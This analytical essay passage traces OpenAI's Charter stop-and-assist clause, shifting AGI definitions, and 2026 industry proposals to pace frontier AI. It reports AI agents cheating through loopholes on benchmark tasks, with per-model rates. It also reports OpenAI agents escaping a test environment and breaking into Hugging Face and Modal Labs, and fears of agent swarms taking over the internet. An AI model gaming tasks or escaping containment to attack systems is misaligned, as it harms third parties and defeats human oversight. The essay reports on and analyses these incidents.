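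Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests the models themselves. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often each agent cheated by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. The tracker gives the figures for OpenAI and for Google's Gemini 4 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives those for Anthropic.

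| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety index score, out of 4 (higher is better) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Runs in which the agent cheated (lower is better) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Anthropic ranks as the most careful laboratory on the first measure and OpenAI on the second. The leader also varies within the index, where Anthropic led in five of the six areas but OpenAI led in risk assessment, with a score of 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

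The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because a company may have excellent policies and a model that cheats, or the reverse. eWeek notes that the index does not certify how safely individual models perform. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks*, argues that small-scale cheating is worth watching because it is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. That is plausible, but a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks gives limited reassurance about higher-stakes ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models.

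The Charter refers to a safety-conscious "project", and it is unclear whether that would mean the company, the team or the particular system that was close to AGI. This makes the clause hard to apply to Google, whose models cheated at different rates: Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

Still, these measures do not rule out Anthropic or Google, because the Charter does not require a rival to be more careful than OpenAI. The best overall grade any company received was a C+, which would fail a strict test but might be enough for "safety-conscious", since that phrase describes an attitude more than a result.

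"Value-aligned" is even harder to judge, as a recent public dispute had shown. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Someone who admired Anthropic's refusal could call the company value-aligned with humanity, but someone at OpenAI could reply that a private company had no business overruling an elected government, and that Anthropic's values were therefore not OpenAI's. Anthropic was also not a simple opponent of military AI. In the index, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers named it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, when they flagged the industry's turn towards military uses as an emerging risk.

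The March argument therefore does not establish that OpenAI was breaking its promise. OpenAI would also have had trouble proving that it was keeping the promise, because it had never published tests for "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" or an estimate of how close its rivals were to building AGI. The argument would have been stronger as a demand that OpenAI publish the tests and the estimate.

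### Profits, panels and the "AGI era"

A promise that depends on AGI needs a stable meaning for the term. While the Charter's definition stayed the same, OpenAI used others elsewhere.

OpenAI's most consequential AGI clause was in its contract with Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", and the published definition of AGI was the one in its Charter. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

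This test is very different from the Charter's definition of AGI. A system could do most office work better than people and still fail because competition kept prices low, while another could pass by dominating one enormous market. The test does include a number, which lawyers need and the Charter's definition lacks. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI still defined AGI in the Charter's words, so it appears to have had one definition for its regulator and another for its main investor.

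In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. They had good reason to want this check, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The stop-and-assist clause instead gives OpenAI a reason to delay, because admitting that a rival is close to AGI would oblige it to stop competing. The clause needed independent verification at least as much, but the panel would check only OpenAI's declarations about its own AGI.

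In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and process in the contract's test for AGI were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI provision. Under the new terms, OpenAI no longer had a major commercial reason to settle what AGI meant.

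OpenAI's leaders could now use the term AGI more freely. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

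Press reports differed on which definition of AGI OpenAI was using. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Within a week, Axios gave the Charter's version, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The choice affects whether Astra counts as AGI. OpenAI says that the model can lay out a circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return, and it helped to improve a mathematical result about prime numbers. These abilities make a decent case that Astra is "generally smarter" than humans. But the Charter's definition also covers nursing, driving and building houses, because OpenAI removed the word "creative" from its draft in 2018.

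Brockman was right about the Microsoft contract, but the Charter had its own AGI trigger. If OpenAI has built AGI, no rival can come close to it "before we do", so the clause has expired without ever applying. Otherwise, a rival could still trigger it, and the arrival of a model this capable suggests that this could happen soon. Brockman's informal claim is the least helpful position for anyone trying to apply the clause, because OpenAI takes credit for reaching AGI without saying what that means for its promise.

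### "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, OpenAI published a statement by Altman called *Our principles*. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the stop-and-assist clause, contains no other promise to stop competing, and does not mention the Charter.

The nearest passage comes under resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". The purpose would be to make sure that they had sufficiently solved serious problems of alignment, safety or society "before proceeding further with our work". (Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The passage shares the Charter's worry about going too fast, but it differs in almost every other respect:

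| | Stop-and-assist clause, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undertaking | "we commit" | "We expect" |
| What sets it off | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | Serious problems remain unsolved |
| What OpenAI does | Stops competing and assists the rival | Works with others before going further |
| Who the partner is | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | Governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts |

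In some ways the new passage is more useful. It would apply even if OpenAI were in the lead or five laboratories were level, and nobody would have to decide which laboratory was ahead or judge a rival's values. "Before proceeding further" implies that OpenAI's own work might have to wait. But the passage states an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment, and Altman gives no example of a problem serious enough and specifies no probability or number of years. OpenAI would decide when such a period began and ended.

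Desmarais reads the new text as a repeal, under a heading saying that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Considerable evidence supports her reading. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) similarly describes Altman as rewriting the company's principles, with the emphasis moving from AGI and long-term risks to power and economics. OpenAI (2026) then treated the five principles as its current ones, writing in its public policy agenda of 3 June that they guided its work and shaped how it built AI. The omission of so unusual a promise from these principles suggests that OpenAI no longer means to keep it.

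The other reading is that Altman restated some of OpenAI's principles and left the Charter alone. He did not announce that the new document replaced the old one. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and on 16 August, when the clause was unchanged. The company introduces it in the present tense, as a description of "the principles we use". OpenAI had promised California six months earlier that it would publish the Charter, so withdrawing the clause would have raised questions with the attorney general. This explains why the Charter stayed up, but it also makes the Charter's presence weaker evidence of what OpenAI intends, since the company may simply be keeping an agreement.

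The clause seems to have lapsed in practice, though nobody repealed it. Critics could still hold OpenAI to the text, and OpenAI could cite it in its own defence, but the company's leaders had stopped listing it among their aims. This fits poorly with the fifth principle, in which Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not explain any decision to drop the clause, and if it still applied, he could have cleared up the confusion by saying so.

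OpenAI could have given reasons for omitting the clause. It had said in 2025 that its old structure suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, not one with many AGI companies. In a blog post that April, Desmarais reports, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that no one had the ring. Someone who believes this should be wary of pledging OpenAI's support to a single leading project. His first principle, democratization, is explicitly about resisting the concentration of power.

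The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* is sceptical of this reasoning. Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, but does not offer competition among many providers as an alternative. OpenAI could therefore remain at the centre and still describe itself as decentralising power. In the Charter's clause, OpenAI at least promised that it might give something up.

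OpenAI later made a more direct case for competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and the company wrote that competition between businesses "drives progress", offers customers alternatives and makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power. In 2018 OpenAI had feared competition in the last stage before AGI enough to promise to withdraw from it, but by the end of 2026 it saw competition as partly a safeguard. *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a proposal that belongs to the debate about slowing down together.

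### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The Charter covers how OpenAI should respond to a careful rival that is winning, but not to a careless one. OpenAI addressed that gap in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

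Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy also moved away from the idea of stopping regardless of what others do. The safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same index ranked Anthropic first, so its reviewers evidently thought a company could back away from a commitment to pause and still be more careful than its competitors.

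A serious argument for provisions like these is that once a rival has released a model that can help people make a weapon, withholding a similar model protects fewer people than before, and the careful laboratory loses customers and influence for little benefit. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone, which it says would only change who is in front.

A conditional rule can even discourage racing. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, if laboratory A knows that B will match whatever it does, A gets 2 points for hurrying and 3 for being careful, so it should be careful. An unconditional promise from B could not create that incentive. B's threat works only if B can see what A is doing and respond in time. The points also leave out everyone else, including the public, which bears part of the risk when the two laboratories lower their safeguards in turn.

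The other weakness is that a laboratory may misjudge a rival's release. Suppose two careful laboratories each release ten models, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging any one of the other's releases to be reckless. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If a laboratory that relaxes its rules seldom tightens them again, the pair's standards will probably fall over time despite both laboratories' good intentions at the start. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before changing its rules should reduce such errors, and its promise to acknowledge a change publicly would let outsiders object.

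The Charter's clause and the 2025 provision do not conflict, since the clause concerns careful rivals and the provision careless ones. But the provision is far easier to invoke. OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was trustworthy, close to AGI and perhaps ahead before stepping aside under the clause, while it would need to find only one developer with a dangerous model and poor safeguards to relax its requirements under the provision. Three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received failing grades in the 2026 index, and Grok 4.7, from xAI's successor SpaceXAI, cheated in 50.9 percent of the runs InternetUA reported. Poor grades and cheating do not make a system high-risk in OpenAI's sense, but they suggest that such a developer would not be hard to find.

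The framework has nevertheless slowed OpenAI down at least once. Fried reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the framework's "critical" threshold and delayed the release to add safety testing. Constantin adds that Altman acknowledged the release had taken longer than hoped. OpenAI accepted the delay despite competition from Anthropic, Meta and Google, which all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. OpenAI also kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities out of the versions it sold to the public.

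## From stepping aside to slowing down together, July to December 2026

OpenAI was applying its own rules to its own model when it delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra testing. By then, people at several competing laboratories were asking for something broader called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, usually at several laboratories together. Unlike the Charter, pacing does not require anyone to drop out of the race or decide which rival deserves help. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability appear within a jurisdiction, such as the United States.

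### The July statement

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

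More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Jack Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress, and Jan Leike, who had complained about OpenAI's missing computing power, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), whereas people had signed the Asilomar principles as individuals. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

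The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. Signing therefore required little of the signers, as it had at Asilomar, and should not have changed anyone's estimate of a rival's intentions much.

The statement was still more realistic than principle 5, because the signers explained why goodwill would not be enough. They described something close to a Prisoner's Dilemma and asked for outside help. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Joshua Greene had made a similar case for the Asilomar principles in 2017, but he hoped to establish norms before anyone had a strong incentive to ignore them, whereas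 the signers in 2026 wrote because those incentives already existed.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face made the request more urgent. The agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Altman said this was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. The demand for pacing predated the breach. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code.

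In August the race briefly seemed to ease. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement. The lull ended about two weeks later with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Twelve September

Astra's release coincided with an argument inside OpenAI about how fast the company could safely go. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in a blog post called "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported on 9 September. His wording left open the possibility of continuing at that speed for a while. He also called for common safety standards and closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, according to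 Outlook Business.

Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down the whole industry for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

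Amodei had changed his mind since January 2026, when he considered slowing AI development basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*. He also thought the 2023 call for a six-month pause had made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, because researchers had models worth studying.

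That is a reasonable explanation of why he did not sign in 2023. It also implies that the best time to pause is when the models are advanced enough to learn from but can still be controlled, and racing laboratories have a motive to believe that time has not come.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
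2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to Amodei's essay the day it was published, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

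It sounded like the start of a pact, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in talks that month, but none of them announced a deal. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

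Nobody outside a laboratory can observe how fast it could have gone. A company that doubled its rate of progress could claim to be pacing itself if it could have tripled that rate. Altman's version of the promise therefore depends heavily on evaluators who can see the plans the company chose not to pursue.

### An accord at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and reports that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law.

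The accord brought the US government into the kind of cooperation that principle 5 had left entirely to AI teams. Amodei later welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But better checks need not slow anyone down, and Trump did not ask for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

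### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI made its most specific proposal on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*th token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

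log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where the last term is for the *N*th token. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69, and one that gives every correct token 0.9 scores about 0.11. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

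Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The passage appears in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

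Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, which he acknowledged would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The scores cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 and come from a test on code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the new rate continues, the industry does not have long to agree on a limit.

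On 30 November OpenAI endorsed the general idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

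Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. This is the closest OpenAI has come since 2018 to naming something it would sacrifice. In his April principles, Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with "other AGI efforts" before going further, and this statement makes that expectation somewhat more concrete.

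However, the two November texts are hard to combine. A log-perplexity of 0.7 describes how well a model predicts a particular set of text, and there is no obvious way to convert that into how much smarter the model is than a person. Someone would have to work out a conversion before OpenAI could use one text to enforce the other.

### Anthropic's measures and its evaluators

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's proposal and wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

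The first is that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, show how large the gap can be:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
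| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a laboratory can change its score by adjusting the training or the format of the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This one is the most important because the cap could make AI less safe even if everyone obeyed it.

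Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also gave a reason to doubt limits on computing power, an idea OpenAI had suggested in 2023. He said better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

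On 30 November, Amodei outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole and limit how fast AI could improve itself, so that the process never became fully automatic. He still thought that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable.

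The evaluators are the best part of Anthropic's plan. In 2017 Ariel Conn asked how teams could check each other without giving away trade secrets, but she left the question open. Outside evaluators address it because they can look at the secrets and publish only a conclusion. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an idea of how this might work that autumn when it examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted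 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

That is a legitimate reason, but it means the facts a rival would most want to see before slowing down are also the facts that would help it speed up. METR could at least report that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. A competitor still has to trust METR, but that is considerably better than having to trust Anthropic.

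### The old promises and the new proposals

| | Principle 5 (2017) | Stop-and-assist clause (2018) | OpenAI's proposals (November 2026) | Anthropic's proposals (September to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All teams developing AI | OpenAI alone | All frontier laboratories | Anthropic first, then laboratories in democracies, then other countries |
| What sets it off | Nothing, since it always applies | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | A model reaches an agreed limit before safety work reaches a milestone | Capabilities outpace safeguards, especially when AI speeds up AI research |
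| Who judges | Not specified | Not specified, so in practice OpenAI | The laboratories, under shared norms they have yet to write | Outside evaluators, and regulators if a law passes |
| How others verify it | No method | No method | Published perplexity scores and shared transparency standards | Evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and several shared measures |
| What governments do | Nothing | Nothing | Cooperate with companies on common standards | Pass laws, support lawful coordination and negotiate with rival states |

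The proposals of 2026 are better designed than either promise. They cover a close race among many laboratories, do not depend on a definition of AGI, and address verification to some extent. But principle 5 and the clause were finished texts that people had adopted, while most of what is in the last two columns is still a proposal.

They also differ from the Charter in who has to stop. The stop-and-assist clause requires the laboratory that is behind to stop competing, whereas a common limit stops the leader first. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70, laboratory A is at 0.72, laboratory B is at 0.80, and both lower theirs by 0.156 a year. A has to stop after about a month and a half, while B can continue for nearly eight months. If the safety milestone takes a year, B catches up and A loses its lead of about six months.

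This is an advantage for safety, since there is less reason to hurry towards a line that nobody may cross. It also means the leader gives up the most by signing. A leader might still prefer this to the Charter's bargain, because it could resume once the milestone was met, while the Charter had no provision for OpenAI to compete again.

### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Many critics suspected the laboratories of acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should police itself. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone. Gomez also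 has an interest, since Cohere would have to follow rules written by larger competitors.

The example of laboratories A and B is a partial reply, because a shared limit takes away the leader's advantage. But Amodei also wants audits, evaluators and risk assessments, which a large company can afford far more easily than a small one. A law could deal with this by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models.

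David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules for their own benefit. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) had listed a similar criticism of the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

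The challenge is fair up to a point. A laboratory can take some steps alone, such as admitting evaluators, and refusing to take them would suggest that it is insincere. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma even a sincere laboratory would decline to slow down much by itself, so Sacks's test cannot use that refusal to distinguish a sincere laboratory from a cynical one.

### Rivals who stay out, and China

One laboratory that refuses to join can spoil an agreement among the rest, just as a third laboratory that kept racing weakened the case for stepping aside. Voluntary pacing does not solve this problem, so Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. AI Futures suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. Two policies that Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, described to Huamani and Chan would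 apply even to companies that had signed no agreement. Governments could hold companies responsible for the risks they create, and they could limit the electricity and water available to data centres.

Domestic laws would not apply to laboratories in China, and Amodei accepts that this limits his second step. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Suppose the American lead is six months. American laboratories could work at half speed for a year, or at three-quarters speed for two years, before a rival at full speed caught up. Either way, they would gain six months for safety work, the same length as their lead.

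Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Pacing among democracies can provide that time only if the lead is at least as long. Otherwise, his third step becomes essential.

He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and he compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. A full slowdown would be the hardest. The missile comparison understates the difficulty of limiting AI, because inspectors can count missiles but the laboratories have not yet agreed on how to measure a model.

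Wachter called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The evidence since then is slightly more encouraging. Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not itself slow AI development, but the two governments would need a channel like it before they could agree on anything harder.

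### Can anyone measure the limit?

Davidmanheim raised a technical objection to Pachocki's limit on the day Pachocki proposed it. Laboratories cut text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one laboratory divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.70.

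Laboratories could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. They would also have to use the same test passage. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can currently compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. A shared test would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Using several measures helps, but they can disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. Some harmless models will be held up if a laboratory must stop when any measure crosses its limit, but if all of them have to cross, a laboratory can keep going by holding one down. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also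 becoming harder to measure.

Elham Tabassi, of the Brookings Institution, told Huamani and Chan that regulation would have less power without scientifically valid ways of testing models. She is right, but a crude limit could still be useful if it was conservative. Road speed limits save lives even though they don't account for the driver's skill or the state of the brakes.

### Slower than before?

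No binding agreement to slow down existed by early December 2026. The White House accord was voluntary, Pachocki's limits had no agreed numbers, and Amodei described his proposals for a law as an early outline. Antitrust law also made it risky for the laboratories to sign a joint pause.

Two laboratories had held back some of their own work. One of them, OpenAI, paused its model training, or at least parts of its frontier development, after the Hugging Face breach. By early September it was releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause was a sensible precaution after OpenAI's own accident, but the company would probably have needed it even without rivals.

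Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence. Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular security incident.

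Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50 percent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and about 9 percent in 14 days. Giving up that much progress is a noticeable sacrifice for a company in a close race, and more convincing than signing a pledge. But both delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted, and a rival could recover from a similar delay within a few months.

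No available measurement shows that the industry as a whole slowed down. OpenAI's loss was falling faster in 2026 than before, and METR found that Anthropic was accelerating. But most of this evidence describes work that began before the September pledges, so it cannot show that the pledges failed. Anthropic's delay, for instance, would not affect a released model until well into 2027.

The older promises played almost no part in these events. The July signers mentioned neither the Charter nor the Asilomar principles, and Amodei traced the idea of slowing AI only as far back as the 2023 pause letter, although he had attended Asilomar and fought for the stop-and-assist clause. Campaigners asked OpenAI about that clause in September, but no laboratory's leaders are known to have cited either promise as a reason to slow down.

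Yet OpenAI's position that month was closer to the clause's triggering condition than in any earlier episode. Brockman believed that AGI had arrived, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and Altman had publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive about safety. Applying the clause would still have been a stretch, because Anthropic's commercial lead did not show that it was closer to AGI, and in Brockman's view OpenAI had already reached it. Altman offered to slow down alongside Anthropic, but nobody at either company publicly suggested that OpenAI should stop competing and help Anthropic.
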